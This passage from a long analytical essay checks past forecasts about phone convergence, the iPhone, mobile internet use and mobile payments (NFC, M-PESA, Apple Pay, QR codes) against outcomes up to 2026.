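Her other evidence was more reasonable. In a survey at the launch, 85% of buyers said they wanted the new phone for the navigation and faster connection, and 51% said they would keep using an iPod as well. Apple had sold 32.8 million iPods in the six months to March 2008, but only 4 million iPhones. Nobody could yet be sure that the phone would replace the music player. But nearly half of the buyers apparently did not plan to use an iPod alongside the phone, and Apple stopped making iPods in 2022.

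The 2007 theory was testable and proved wrong. According to Pressman, more than a billion iPhones had been sold by 2017, and for most people the phone, the email device and the music player became one product. People now routinely use phones for everything on the 2005 list, although a blood sugar reading also needs a sensor on the skin.

After the reclassification, however, the theory became almost impossible to refute. Nearly every successful combined device has some new feature, so a supporter can call it divergence and use the word convergence only for failures. Supporters can then fit the theory to any sales figures, but they cannot use it to predict them. To make it testable again, the Rieses would have needed a definition that did not depend on sales, such as calling a device convergent if it does the work of two or more devices that people currently buy separately. By that definition,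 the smartphone is one of the most successful convergent products ever made.

The Rieses were right that some categories would stay separate. Most households still have both a television and a computer, and many people have added a tablet or a smartwatch. A weaker theory, that convergence often fails and companies overrate it, would have held up, but nobody could have used it to predict how the iPhone would do.

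### Three predictions about the iPhone

In January 2007, soon after Apple announced the iPhone, Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said that it cost $500 even with a contract and that business customers would not want it because it had no keyboard, according to Fortune's *The great iPhone death watch*. At the end of April he said there was "no chance" that it would get a significant market share. He said he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60%, 70% or 80% of the 1.3 billion phones sold than have the 2% or 3% that Apple might get.

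Ballmer's number was about right for a few years, though people often quote his forecast as one of the worst predictions in business. Makers shipped 1.17 billion phones of all kinds in 2009 and 1.39 billion in 2010, according to Semiconductor Today's *Mobile phone market grows 17.9% year-on-year in Q4* (2011). Apple's share was therefore 2.1% in 2009 and 3.4% in 2010. Ballmer gave no date, and the forecast failed later. In the last quarter of 2024, Apple had 23.2% of the smartphone market, according to IDC (2025). Including basic phones would reduce that share somewhat, but not to anywhere near 3%.

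Ballmer based his forecast on the iPhone's high price and lack of a physical keyboard. Apple cut the price within months, and in 2008 the new model sold for $199 with a contract in the United States. Buyers did not mind typing on glass. Ballmer's hopes for Microsoft were much less accurate than his forecast for Apple, as Windows had 1% of smartphones by the end of 2015.

In June 2007 Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School said that the iPhone's chance of success was limited because existing phone makers were "heavily motivated to beat" it. He based this on his theory of disruptive innovation. Under the theory, newcomers tend to win with cheap or simple products that established companies see no reason to fight over, but when they offer a better version of what the leaders already sell to their best customers, the leaders fight back and usually win.

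The phone makers were motivated, and for a while they did well. Nokia's smartphone shipments rose by 48% in 2010, and those of Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry, rose by 41%. But Apple's rose by 89%, and within a few years Nokia and Research In Motion had lost nearly all of their market share. Christensen later said that he had compared the iPhone with the wrong product, and that it had disrupted the laptop. This is more plausible than calling the iPhone 3G divergent, because many people did start to use a phone for things they had done on a laptop. But it raises a similar difficulty, because somebody has to choose the right product to compare the newcomer with before using the theory to make a prediction. His forecast is also hard to score, because a "limited" chance of success could mean 5% or 40%.

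Gene Munster, who analysed Apple for the investment bank Piper Jaffray, correctly forecast in June 2007 that iPhone sales would rise rapidly in 2009, and he advised investors to own Apple shares by then. He expected the iPhone to attract more than just phone customers because it combined an iPod with a phone. Laura Ries had expected it to fail because it combined devices. Apple shipped 25.1 million iPhones in 2009, and its share price more than doubled in the three years after Munster's advice.

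One success is weak evidence of skill. Apple's shares rose partly because of its computers and, from 2010, the iPad. Munster also spent years wrongly predicting that Apple would sell a television set.

The surviving quotations can't establish that nearly everyone misjudged the iPhone. Fortune took its collection from a website for Apple investors, which had built on a list of sceptics compiled by a site for Apple enthusiasts. Neither site had much reason to include people who had been right. Pressman's selection is more balanced and includes several of them, such as the technology columnist David Pogue, who asked in September 2007 how many of the millions carrying both an iPod and a phone would love to carry one device.

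The collections are more useful for the reasons the sceptics gave. Ed Colligan, who ran Palm, thought computer companies would not simply work out how to make a decent phone after others had struggled for years. The consultant Jack Gold thought developers would not write programs for the iPhone until it had sold in large numbers, and that it would not sell in large numbers without their programs. This was a real problem, and similar ones helped to stop the automated home and payment by phone. The iPhone avoided it because people bought millions of iPhones for the programs Apple supplied, before Apple opened its store for other companies' programs in July 2008. When Fortune published its list, owners had 100,000 programs to choose from.

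### Kurzweil's invisible computers

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted instead that computers would become essentially invisible at the beginning of the next decade. Manufacturers would weave them into clothing and embed them in furniture and the surroundings, and people would see images through their glasses or contact lenses. Everyone would have a constant, fast wireless internet connection.

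The forecast of a wireless connection was good for people in rich countries, though not for everyone. The rest was wrong for 2010. Cars and washing machines had contained computers that nobody noticed for years, but the computers that people started to use in the early 2010s were phones, which they held in front of their faces for hours a day. Clothing with electronics is still rare in 2026. Some people wear a watch, a ring or a pair of glasses with a computer inside, but most of these rely on a phone nearby. Displays in glasses are already more than 15 years behind the forecast.

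Like the European scenarios of 2001, the prediction put computing in the surroundings, which people replace much less often than their phones.

### What internet experts expected for 2020

Between December 2007 and March 2008, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked 578 experts and 618 other people about the internet of 2020. *The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008) reported that 77% of the experts mostly agreed with a statement about mobile phones and 22% mostly disagreed. Of all 1,196 participants, 81% mostly agreed.

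Participants had to judge the paragraph-long statement as a whole. Its central claim was that the phone would be the primary internet connection "and the only one" for a majority of the world's people. Anderson and Rainie acknowledged that people sometimes agreed with only part of a statement, and noted that they had written it to provoke responses, not as a formal forecast. They had invited participants through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the result does not represent experts in general. The 77% is the share of experts who agreed with the statement, not the probability they gave it of coming true.

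The table scores each claim separately, mainly using two estimates for 2020. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimated that about 60% of the world's people used the internet. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated that just over 4 billion people, or 51%, used it on a mobile phone.

| Claim about 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| The phone has significant computing power | True |
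| It is the primary internet connection for a majority of the world's people | Borderline, probably just false |
| It is the only connection for a majority of the world's people | False |
| It provides information at a relatively low price | True in most countries, but not in the poorest |
| Most operators accept universal standards, so people can move between countries fairly easily | Mostly true, though using a phone abroad could be expensive |
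| The poorer three-quarters of the world's people make up at least half of internet users | True |
| "One laptop per child" and similar projects succeed "on many levels" | Too vague to score |

The claim about the primary connection was only narrowly wrong. If 51% of people used the internet on a phone, even a few office workers who mostly used a computer would bring the share who relied mainly on a phone below half. The claim was probably true a year or two later. In 2020 it was already clearly true if limited to internet users, which may be what many of the experts had in mind.

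The claim that the phone would be most people's only internet connection was far from true. With 40% of people offline, about five in six internet users would have needed to lack any other way to connect, but the ITU estimated that nearly half of the world's households had a computer. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008), the press release about the survey, left this claim out of its summary and kept only the one about the primary connection. This made the experts' forecast look better than the statement they had endorsed.

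The claim about poorer people can be checked without income data. In 2020, 60% of the world was online. Even if that included everyone in the richest quarter of the population, they made up 25 / 60, or 42%, of internet users, which leaves at least 58% for everyone else. The claim had to come true once half the world was online, so it added little to a forecast that the internet would keep growing. The starting figure was 30%, which the report dates to 2005 and the press release to 2007.

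The One Laptop per Child project hoped to distribute 100 million or more laptops but distributed about 3 million. Experts who read "on many levels" literally should probably have disagreed with the statement.

On the whole the experts did well. Anderson and Rainie cite an estimate that only 11% of mobile phones could connect to the internet in 2007, so the experts were not just extending the present when they agreed that the phone would become the main internet connection for most of the world. Some written comments went too far. One anonymous participant expected several billion phones a year to be sold by 2020, most of them able to use the internet. Makers shipped 1.3 billion smartphones in 2014 and only 1.24 billion in 2024, according to IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Shipments Grew 6.4% in 2024, Despite Macro Challenges* (2025). Josh Quittner, an editor at Fortune, thought telephones would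 be relics and people would carry a screen for reading and talk through a small earpiece. He described the equipment fairly well, although people kept calling it a phone.

The same experts were less accurate about what would come after the phone. In the survey, 64% mostly agreed that people would commonly dictate to their devices in public and type in the air on keyboards only they could see. Another statement, that most well-equipped internet users would spend part of their waking hours linked to virtual worlds or augmented reality, had 55% mostly agreeing. By 2020 people did talk to their phones and speakers, and many played games in virtual worlds, but hardly anyone typed in the air.

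## 2004 to 2013: forecasts of paying by tapping a phone

A phone could replace a bank card only if banks and shops took part, whereas it could replace a camera or an organiser on its own. From 2004 the leading idea was that customers would pay by holding their phones to a reader at the till, using a short-range radio technology called near-field communication (NFC). Research firms forecast how many phones would contain an NFC chip and how much people would spend with them. They also forecast the total value of mobile payments, and by 2013 most of that total came from people sending money to one another, which did not need NFC.

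### How a tapped payment works

In the design that banks and operators promoted in the late 2000s, the phone imitated a contactless bank card:

1. Before the first payment, the customer's bank sends the card details over the mobile network to a secure chip in the phone. This chip may be part of the SIM card, which the operator supplies, or the manufacturer may build it into the phone.
2. The cashier enters the price. The customer holds the phone within a few centimetres of the shop's reader, which is sending out a radio signal.
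3. The phone's NFC chip picks up the signal and passes the reader's request to the secure chip, which replies with the account number and a code that works only once.
4. The shop's terminal sends the price, account number and code to the shop's bank, which forwards them through a card network, such as Visa, to the customer's bank.
5. The customer's bank checks the code and the account, then approves or refuses the payment.

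Five kinds of company therefore had to act. Handset makers had to include the chip, and operators had to order phones with it. Banks had to issue cards for phones, card networks had to set the technical rules, and shops had to buy readers. ABI Research's Jonathan Collins called the operators "gatekeepers" because they bought most of the phones, according to RFID Journal's *Research Firm Increasingly Bearish on NFC* (2007).

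Each company had a reason to wait for the others. Ezell (2009) pointed out in *Explaining International IT Application Leadership*, a report for a Washington think tank, that shops would not pay for readers until many customers had suitable phones, and customers would not want the phones until many shops had readers. A shop that installed a reader paid the whole cost, while banks, operators and other shops shared the benefit. Replacing every payment terminal in the United States could cost more than $10 billion, and nobody had agreed to pay for it.

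### Japan's wallet phones

In Japan, a few large companies paid to get both the phones and the shop readers into use. In July 2004, NTT DoCoMo, the largest mobile operator, began selling phones with FeliCa, a contactless chip that Sony had developed. *Complex Landscapes* (Bradford and Hayashi, 2007) reports that the other two main operators adopted FeliCa in 2005. Sony and DoCoMo spent tens of millions of euros to make sure that shops had readers, according to Forrester's *Mobile contactless payments in Europe* (2009).

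Banks played a smaller role in Japan's payment systems than in the card-based design. Three of the six main systems were prepaid. The customer loaded money in advance and the chip held the balance, so a reader could deduct a train fare or the price of a drink without contacting a bank. One phone could hold several of these systems, but at first each needed its own reader. Ezell found that some shops had four readers at the till.

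According to Ezell, 73% of Japanese phones could make payments by 2009, and 17 million people paid with them. That was about one in eight residents. *Mobile payments used by 10% of Japanese* (IP Carrier, 2011) reports a survey in which about 10% of mobile users had paid with their phone in December 2010. Forrester concluded that the Japanese market was only reaching critical mass and was not yet a mass market.

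Most Japanese who made contactless payments used a plastic card. Ezell put the number of regular card users at 65 million, almost four times the number who paid by phone. In Celent's *Taking Another Look At Japan*, an analyst reported that the overwhelming majority of commuters he watched in Tokyo tapped cards. He admitted that his method was unscientific, but Celent also estimated that phones accounted for 17% of the country's contactless payment accounts, counting only the phone accounts in active use.

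South Korea had started earlier, with less success. Two operators launched infrared payment in late 2002, but customers had to scroll through several menus, and the two operators' phones needed different readers. Banks were unenthusiastic because the operators wanted a large share of their card revenue. A smaller operator, LG Telecom, did better in 2003 by letting a bank control the chip, though its service was for banking and transport rather than shopping. Ezell counted nearly 4 million Koreans paying by phone in 2009.

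Bradford and Hayashi, who worked for a regional branch of the US central bank, thought in 2007 that Americans would adopt mobile payment "sooner rather than later". They reasoned that demand for contactless cards would bring readers into shops, and phones could then use the same readers. This reasoning was sensible but incomplete. American shops had more than 500,000 readers by October 2009, but a customer with a contactless card already had most of the phone's convenience, and evidence from Japan suggested that many would keep using the card.

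### How many phones would have the chip

ABI Research forecast in early 2006 that more than half of all mobile phones would have NFC by 2010. In September 2006 it cut its forecast to 450 million NFC phones in 2011, or 30% of the total, and blamed operators for trying to recover the cost of the chip from payments alone, according to The Register's *The NFC revolution is running late* (2006). In April 2007 it cut the forecast again, to 292 million in 2012.

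ABI overestimated NFC shipments even for the year in progress. In January 2008 it cut its figure for 2007 from 1.1 million to 650,000 and its forecast for 2008 from 9.8 million to 6.5 million. RFID Journal's *NFC Projections Revised Down (Again)* (2008) reported that ABI left its long-term forecasts unchanged. To meet them, shipments would have to grow about 45-fold in four years.

Juniper Research, a British firm, predicted in July 2008 that one in five phones shipped in 2013 would have an NFC chip. By 2013, manufacturers had begun to include the chip in many smartphones, whether or not buyers would use it.

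| Forecast | Year | NFC phones forecast | Later figure | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI, early 2006 | 2010 | 500 million | 53 million (iSuppli) | about 9.5 |
| ABI, September 2006 | 2011 | 450 million | 44 to 106 million (Informa, IHS iSuppli) | about 4 to 10 |
| ABI, April 2007 | 2012 | 292 million | 125 million (ABI) | 2.3 |
| Juniper, July 2008 | 2013 | 20% of phones | 18.2% of phones (IHS) | 1.1 |
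| iSuppli, December 2010 | 2014 | 220 million | 416 million, expected early that year (IHS) | 0.5 |

The Register gives ABI's first forecast as 500 million phones, and RFID Journal's *NFC Taking Off More Slowly Than Expected* (2007) gives the year. The lower figure for 2011 is a forecast Informa made during that year, reported in IP Carrier's *Mobile NFC* (2011). The higher figure, from Eddy's *Mobile Payment Transaction Value to Top $235 Billion in 2013* (2013), covers only Android phones and is hard to reconcile with IHS's count of 120 million phones of all kinds in 2012. ABI's count for 2012 comes from ABI Research's *NFC Device and Secure Element Shipments to Grow 120% in 2013* (2013), and IHS's figures for 2013 and 2014 come from SecureIDNews' *Consultancy* (2014). iSuppli's forecast and its estimate for 2010 come from The Next Web's *Shipments of NFC-enabled smartphones to quadruple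 by 2014* (2010).

Juniper's forecast of the share of shipments was very nearly right. Its September 2008 forecast that 700 million people would have NFC phones by 2013, reported in SecureIDNews' *Juniper predicts 700 million NFC cell phones by 2013* (2008), was slightly less accurate. Japanese operators had received about 50 million FeliCa phones when it made that forecast. Adding the shipments for 2010 to 2013 gives a total of 540 to 600 million, but people had replaced many of those phones by the end of 2013. The forecast was therefore probably too high by a factor of at least 1.2, which is still a small error over five years.

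By the end of 2010, forecasts of the number of NFC phones had become too low. Forecasts of spending were still much too high, because people could not pay with an NFC phone until a bank had issued a card for it and a shop had installed a reader.

### How Juniper reached $600 billion

Juniper published five forecasts of the value of mobile payments in little more than a year.

| Date | What Juniper counted | Forecast |
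|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | All mobile payments | $22 billion in 2011 |
| October 2007 | Payments by NFC and other "physical" methods | $11.5 billion in 2011 |
| 1 July 2008 | Purchases of digital and physical goods | over $300 billion in 2013 |
| 15 July 2008 | NFC payments | over $75 billion in 2013 |
| September 2008 | Goods, NFC payments and money transfers | over $600 billion in 2013 |

Juniper's forecasts of $11.5 billion and $300 billion, made nine months apart, covered different markets. Finextra's *M-payments value to hit $300bn in 2013* compared them as if they covered the same one, which would mean Juniper had multiplied its forecast by 26. The rise has three parts.

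The first part is a wider definition. SecureIDNews' *12% of mobile phones will have NFC support* (2007) reprinted the October announcement, which limited the $11.5 billion to physical methods of payment. Finextra's *Mobile payments to soar* gave the $22 billion for all methods, 1.9 times as much. The second part is two more years of growth. Juniper expected the whole market to grow from $2 billion in 2007 to $22 billion in 2011, or 82% a year. At that rate, it would reach about $73 billion in 2013, 3.3 times the 2011 figure.

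That leaves a factor of 4.1, from $73 billion to $300 billion. Juniper had lowered its growth forecast to just over fivefold in five years, or about 38% a year, less than half the earlier rate. But reaching $300 billion at that rate implies a market of nearly $60 billion in 2008, and only a year before, Juniper had put the whole market at $2 billion. Real spending could not have risen so fast, so Juniper must have counted purchases it had previously left out.

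Tickets were probably the largest addition. Juniper expected them to make up more than 40% of the $300 billion, or at least $120 billion. Earlier in 2008 it had forecast that phones would receive tickets worth $87 billion in 2011. Its 2007 forecast for all mobile payments in 2011 was only $22 billion, which cannot have included tickets on this scale. Some passengers may also have paid for a ticket on a computer and only received it on the phone.

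The rise from $300 billion to $600 billion came entirely from a wider definition. Transfers and NFC payments made up half of the new total, according to Comms Business' *Mobile money transfer and NFC to make up 50% of mobile payments*, so purchases of goods stayed at about $300 billion. NFC accounted for $75 billion of the other $300 billion, leaving about $225 billion for transfers.

Juniper's view of NFC itself had hardly changed. SecureIDNews' *NFC phones to generate $75 billion in payment transactions within five years* (2008) reported that the firm expected NFC payments to grow more than fivefold between 2011 and 2013, which implies just under $15 billion in 2011. Juniper's previous forecast for that year, which used a slightly wider definition, was $11.5 billion.

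The accuracy of the 2007 forecasts also depends on the definition. Informa estimated that people would pay $2.4 billion by NFC phone in 2011, which makes Juniper's forecast of $11.5 billion about 4.8 times too high. Juniper had expected 52 million users, about three times Informa's 16.7 million. Juniper Research's *Mobile Payments for Physical Goods = $170 Billion by 2015* (2011) put purchases of physical goods by phone at $60 billion for 2011, but these were mostly orders through a shop's app or website. Comparing the forecast for "physical payments" with this figure for "physical goods" would make the forecast wrongly appear five times too low.

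### The comparison with Gartner

In June 2013 Gartner estimated that mobile payments worldwide would reach $235.4 billion that year. It expected money transfers to make up about 71% of the total and NFC payments about 2%, according to Finextra's *Mobile payments set for strong global growth but NFC stalls* (2013). Juniper's 2008 forecasts for these two categories were off by very different factors when compared with Gartner's estimates.

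| Kind of payment in 2013 | Juniper, 2008 | Gartner, 2013 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mobile payments | $600 billion | $235.4 billion | 2.5 |
| Money transfers | about $225 billion | about $167 billion | 1.3 |
| NFC payments | $75 billion | about $4.7 billion | 16 |
| Everything else, mainly purchases | about $300 billion | about $64 billion | 4.7 |

Juniper and Gartner counted different things. In July 2011 Juniper put that year's mobile payments at $240 billion and forecast $670 billion for 2015, according to The Global Treasurer's *Mobile Payments Market to Almost Triple in Value by 2015, Predicts Juniper* (2011). Gartner counted only $163.1 billion for 2012. If Juniper's market grew by the same percentage each year, it would have reached about $400 billion in 2013, and the error factor for the total would fall to 1.5. This comparison favors Juniper because it tests one of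 the firm's forecasts against another.

The NFC result depends much less on definitions. Gartner rounded NFC's share to 2%, so Juniper's forecast could have been too high by a factor of anywhere from 13 to 21. Gartner also expected NFC to account for only 5% of a $721 billion market in 2017, or about $36 billion, which is less than half of what Juniper had expected for 2013.

Juniper was fairly accurate about how much money people would transfer, but not about where they would transfer it. It expected the Far East, Western Europe and North America to account for more than 70% of transfers by value. In Gartner's figures for 2013, Africa was ahead of every other region for mobile payments as a whole, even though its people were much poorer.

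### Google Wallet, Isis and the shrinking forecasts

Two American services were supposed to bring NFC payment into ordinary use. Google launched Google Wallet in September 2011, at first for one phone model on the network of Sprint, the third-largest operator. The other three national operators, Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, were developing a rival called Isis. Verizon would not support Google's service on its phones because Google wanted to use the secure chip. Isis began trials in two cities in October 2012 but did not open nationally until November 2013. The operators had the power over handsets that ABI had described, and they used it to block a competitor.

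Isis still needed customers to get a suitable SIM card and shops to have readers. North American operators, mainly the members of Isis, received about 24 million NFC SIM cards in 2013, according to NFC Times' *SIM vendor group contends NFC SIM growth healthy*. Most of the cards arrived in the second half of the year, so Isis had far more cards than it could have had users.

Gartner named both services as disappointments when it cut its forecast for NFC payments in 2016 from $38 billion to $22 billion. Its forecasts of total mobile payments had been much more accurate. In 2012 it expected $171.5 billion that year, 5% more than it later counted, based on figures in MediaPost's *Mobile Payments To Top $235 Billion In 2013* (2013). NFC was such a small part of the total that a forecaster could badly misjudge it and still get the total nearly right.

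After Apple left NFC out of the iPhone 5 in September 2012, Juniper also cut its forecast for NFC payments in shops in 2017, from $180 billion to $110 billion, according to MacPrices' *Mobile NFC Growth Forecast Scaled Back to $110bn in Transactions by 2017*. It barely changed its forecast for the share of smartphones with an NFC chip. Juniper argued that Apple's decision had made shops less willing to install readers. This is plausible, but most shops had not installed readers before the decision either.

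In 2013 the consultancy Market Platform Dynamics charted together the NFC forecasts made since 2009. PYMNTS's *The Data and the Hype* reported that each year's new forecast started lower than the last, usually by a lot. Hardly anyone had remarked on this decline before Gartner's announcement that year. The article blamed analysts for basing their forecasts on other people's forecasts of phone and terminal shipments, and for ignoring how few shops had readers and how little interest customers had shown.

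Forecasters still expected a steep rise, though from a lower starting point. In 2011 Informa expected NFC payments to grow from $2.4 billion to more than $71 billion over the four years to 2015, or 133% a year. The 2015 figure was nearly as much as Juniper had forecast for 2013.

Forrester correctly predicted in 2009 that contactless mobile payment would not become mainstream "anytime soon", and it gave good reasons. It expected conflicting interests, the wait for phones and readers, and the difficulty of changing people's habits to hold the technology back, and it argued that tapping a phone was only slightly better than using cash or a card. Forrester still believed in the long-term potential of NFC, but that part of its forecast can't be scored because it gave no date or amount.

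### M-PESA

Few people in Kenya had cards, and someone working in Nairobi might send money to family in the countryside by hiding it in a parcel and putting the parcel on a bus. In March 2007 the mobile operator Safaricom launched M-PESA, which let people send money by phone.

The sender gives cash to an agent, usually a shop that already sells phone credit, and the agent transfers the same amount of electronic money to the sender's account. The sender chooses the payment option from a menu on the phone, then enters the recipient's number, the amount and a PIN, and the phone sends the instruction by text message. The recipient can then collect cash from another agent. Safaricom's system holds real money in a bank to match all the electronic money it issues.

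According to Hughes and Lonie's *M-PESA* (2007), Vodafone, which owned part of Safaricom, originally designed M-PESA for borrowers repaying small loans. It developed the service with a British government grant of nearly £1 million. The pilot began in October 2005 with eight agent shops and nearly 500 clients of Faulu Kenya, a small-loans company.

The clients used M-PESA for much more than loans. One woman sent her husband the bus fare home after a robbery. Some people deposited cash before a journey and withdrew it when they arrived, and businesses used the service to keep money safe overnight. Faulu struggled to match the electronic payments with its paper records. Vodafone and Safaricom therefore dropped loan repayment from the national launch and marketed the service with the slogan "Send Money Home".

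This version needed far less cooperation than NFC. It worked on basic phones with a new SIM card, and an agent needed a $40 phone instead of a card reader. Safaricom controlled the network, ran the accounts and already had hundreds of dealers who could become agents. *Mobile Payments go Viral* credits Safaricom with a strategy that quickly attracted enough customers to avoid the standoff that holds back new payment systems. The product was also useful from the start, because customers could send money home without waiting for shops to accept it.

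The original plan for M-PESA was to have 350,000 customers by the end of the first year, according to Vodafone (2017). It had 2.07 million by then, according to Business Daily's *Michael Joseph looks back at M-Pesa growth seven years later*, so the plan's error factor was 0.17. Joseph, who ran Safaricom, had raised the target to a million soon after the launch. Lonie told How we made it in Africa (*M-PESA recognised as one of the world’s best mobile money services*) that her team thought he was joking. Within four years, nearly 70% of Kenyan adults had adopted the service.

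### Who had forecast money transfers?

The earliest clear evidence came from a study of how Africans used their phones, which Gamos, a small British consultancy, began in 2001 with the Commonwealth Telecommunications Organisation. In three countries, the researchers found people buying phone credit in the city and texting the code to relatives, who could use the credit or sell it for cash. Their 2003 report suggested that phone companies consider offering money transfers. Batchelor, who worked on the study, says in *Changing the Financial Landscape of Africa* (2012) that the researchers also proposed the idea to Vodafone in 2004. He has an interest in claiming some credit for M-PESA, but the report made its suggestion four years before M-PESA launched. The researchers did not forecast how much money people would send. A manager at Western Union, the money transfer company, told them that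 phones would never threaten its core business.

In 2002, the commercial forecaster Frost & Sullivan predicted a large share for payments between individuals, but its forecast was probably for Europe, where most people could already send money through a bank.

In February 2007, a month before M-PESA's launch, the GSMA said that mobile phones could help quadruple international remittances to more than $1 trillion by 2012. The World Bank later estimated remittances in 2012 at a little over $500 billion, only a small part of which was sent by phone. The GSMA made the claim while announcing its own transfer programme, so it was closer to a sales pitch than a forecast. The claim also focused on migrants abroad, while M-PESA grew through transfers within one country.

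Juniper identified the right use in July 2007, when it said that transfers by text message would drive most of the growth in mobile payments, according to iTnews' *Mobile payments to ring up US$11bn by 2011*. But its total of $22 billion for 2011 was much too low. Its 2008 forecast, which implied $225 billion of transfers in 2013, was much closer. duPont's *The Future of Mobile Banking, Part II* (2009) reported that by November 2009 Juniper was forecasting only $65 billion for 2014, mostly from migrants in rich countries. If that covered all transfers, it was less than 40% of what Gartner counted for 2013. If it covered only transfers between countries, it left out domestic transfers, which M-PESA had made popular.

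Also in November 2009, Gartner ranked money transfer first among consumer mobile applications for 2012, mobile payment sixth and NFC seventh, according to Baruch College's *Gartner Releases Top 10 Consumer Mobile Applications for 2012*. It ranked these three correctly by the amount of money involved. DuPont understood the list as a ranking by popularity, and by that measure it was wrong, because far more people used their phones in 2012 to search and browse the web, which Gartner had ranked third and fourth, than to transfer money. M-PESA had been running for more than two years when Gartner published the ranking, so Gartner could see the demand for transfers in Kenya, but it had no comparable evidence of demand for NFC outside Japan and South Korea.

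## 2014 to 2026: what people use now, and how late it came

Apple left NFC out of the iPhone 5 but added it to the iPhone 6 in September 2014, and launched its payment service, Apple Pay, in the United States the following month. Ten years later, Americans used a phone for about a third of their payments, but for only one in nine purchases in shops. About half of American homes with internet access now have home automation, mostly without the central hub that forecasters expected.

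### What Apple Pay changed

Banks and operators had promoted a design that often stored the card details on a SIM card that the operator controlled. Apple put the secure chip in its own phone and left the operators out. To set up the service, the customer photographs a bank card or types in its number. The bank approves the card and sends the phone a substitute number, which works only from that phone. At the till, the customer holds the phone to the reader and confirms with a fingerprint or, on newer models, a face scan. The payment goes through the card network like any other contactless card payment, so a shop that accepts contactless cards needs no new equipment.

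NFC payment had needed five kinds of company to agree, and this removed one of them. The operators' own service, Isis, which had been renamed Softcard, closed in March 2015.

American shops also had a new reason to replace their terminals. From October 2015 the card networks made shops without chip-card terminals liable for some kinds of fraud, and many of the new terminals could also read contactless cards and phones. Shops therefore bought many of the readers that nobody had agreed to pay for in 2009, whether or not they cared about phone payments. Some resisted Apple Pay. The pharmacy chains CVS and Rite Aid switched off contactless payment within days of Apple Pay's launch because they were backing CurrentC, a rival service owned by retailers. CurrentC closed in 2016 without opening nationally.

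### How Americans pay

Each October the Federal Reserve has a representative sample of Americans record every payment they make over three days. O'Brien and Phelps (2026), in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, found that the average consumer made 47 payments a month in 2025, including 16 by credit card, 15 by debit card and six in cash. Cards accounted for about two-thirds of all payments and cash for 14%.

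Phones do not appear in that breakdown, because someone who taps an iPhone at a till is still paying by card. The survey asks separately which device people used. For October 2024, Foster, Greene and Stavins (2025), in *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, put the share of payments made with a phone or other mobile device at 32%, up from 28% a year earlier. The share varied greatly with the kind of payment:

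| Kind of payment | Share made with a mobile device, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Purchases made remotely | 89% |
| Payments to another person | 50% |
| Bills | 31% |
| Purchases made in person | 11% |

The average consumer made 15 mobile payments that month. Applying these shares to the number of payments of each kind gives about eight remote purchases, three purchases in person, three bills and one payment to another person. Federal Reserve Financial Services (2025) gave a total of 11 for 2024, up from four in 2018. That total matches the number of purchases alone, so it probably leaves out bills and payments between people.

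In the Atlanta Fed podcast *We're at a Cusp Now in Payments* (2026), Claire Greene, who works on the survey, called remote shopping the "killer app" for mobile payment. She said that only 1% of consumers reported making a mobile payment in 2010, and that many of those payments were probably donations by text message. By 2024 the figure was 70%. This measure makes adoption look more complete than it is, because it counts someone who bought one thing on a phone in a year the same as someone who never carries a card.

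If the three or so purchases American adults make in person by phone each month averaged only $20, well below the $68 average for all purchases, roughly 260 million adults would spend close to $200 billion a year this way. Juniper had expected NFC payments worldwide to exceed $75 billion in 2013. The United States alone had almost certainly passed that level by 2024, even though some of these purchases used a shop's own app or a code on the screen instead of NFC. The forecast was at most 11 years early, and probably several years less.

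People still carry wallets. In 2025, 76% of American consumers carried cash on at least one of their three survey days, and almost all of them own a payment card. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services (2026), cash payments fell from 12 a month in 2017 to six in 2025, while credit and debit card payments rose from 20 to 31. The forecasters were right that cash use would decline, but most of the growth was in payments from card accounts, which existed before the smartphone and can be used with or without one.

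### Europe taps its cards

In the euro area, mobile payments made up 9% of transactions in shops and other physical places in the latest European Central Bank survey, up from 6% in 2024. The survey covered 51,551 people in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Cards accounted for 45% of these transactions and cash for 44%, according to EconoTimes' *Cards overtake cash in euro area shops for first time, ECB says* (2026). Cash had already fallen from 59% in 2022 to 52% in 2024, according to the ECB's *Study on the payment attitudes of consumers in the euro area (SPACE)* (2024).

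The American and European figures for phones are close, at 11% and 9%. But the Federal Reserve's figure covers only purchases, while the European one covers payments at any physical place of sale, including ticket machines and public offices.

Europeans have taken up contactless payment much faster than payment by phone. The ECB (2026) counted 32.9 billion contactless card payments in the second half of 2025, or about 16 a month per inhabitant. In Germany, almost nine in ten card payments are contactless, but customers used a phone or watch for only 19.3% of cashless payments at tills in 2025, according to Euro Security's *Smartphones instead of wallets* (2026). Roughly four in five contactless payments in Germany were therefore still made with a plastic card. By 2009, Japan had also taken up contactless payment faster than phone payment.

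However, the German phone share grew by half in a year, from 12.8% of cashless till payments in 2024. Phones accounted for 9.3% of all till payments, including cash, in 2025, about the same as in the euro area as a whole.

Eunews (2026) reported that the share of euro area businesses saying they accept mobile payment rose from 36% in 2024 to 68% in 2026, while card acceptance stayed at 88%. Some of the rise may come from managers learning that their terminals can take phones, since a terminal that reads contactless cards can usually read a phone too. Forecasters in the 2000s thought the main obstacle was a lack of readers. By the mid-2020s most European shops had readers, but nine in ten payments in shops still did not involve a phone.

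### China and India did it without NFC

In China and India, cheaper technology made paying by phone an everyday habit. A Chinese shop can accept payment with a printed QR code. The customer scans it in an app, usually Alipay or WeChat Pay, enters the price and confirms it. The app takes the money from a balance held with the payment company or from a linked bank account. In larger shops, the customer shows a code on the phone and the cashier scans it. A market stall needs only a sheet of paper, so sellers largely avoided the wait for expensive readers that had held back NFC.

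China's central bank counts more than a trillion payments a year through companies of this kind, about two a day for every resident. Some are gifts between friends or transfers between a person's own accounts, so the number of purchases is lower. According to the official register of internet use, just over a billion people were paying online at the end of 2024, about nine in ten internet users.

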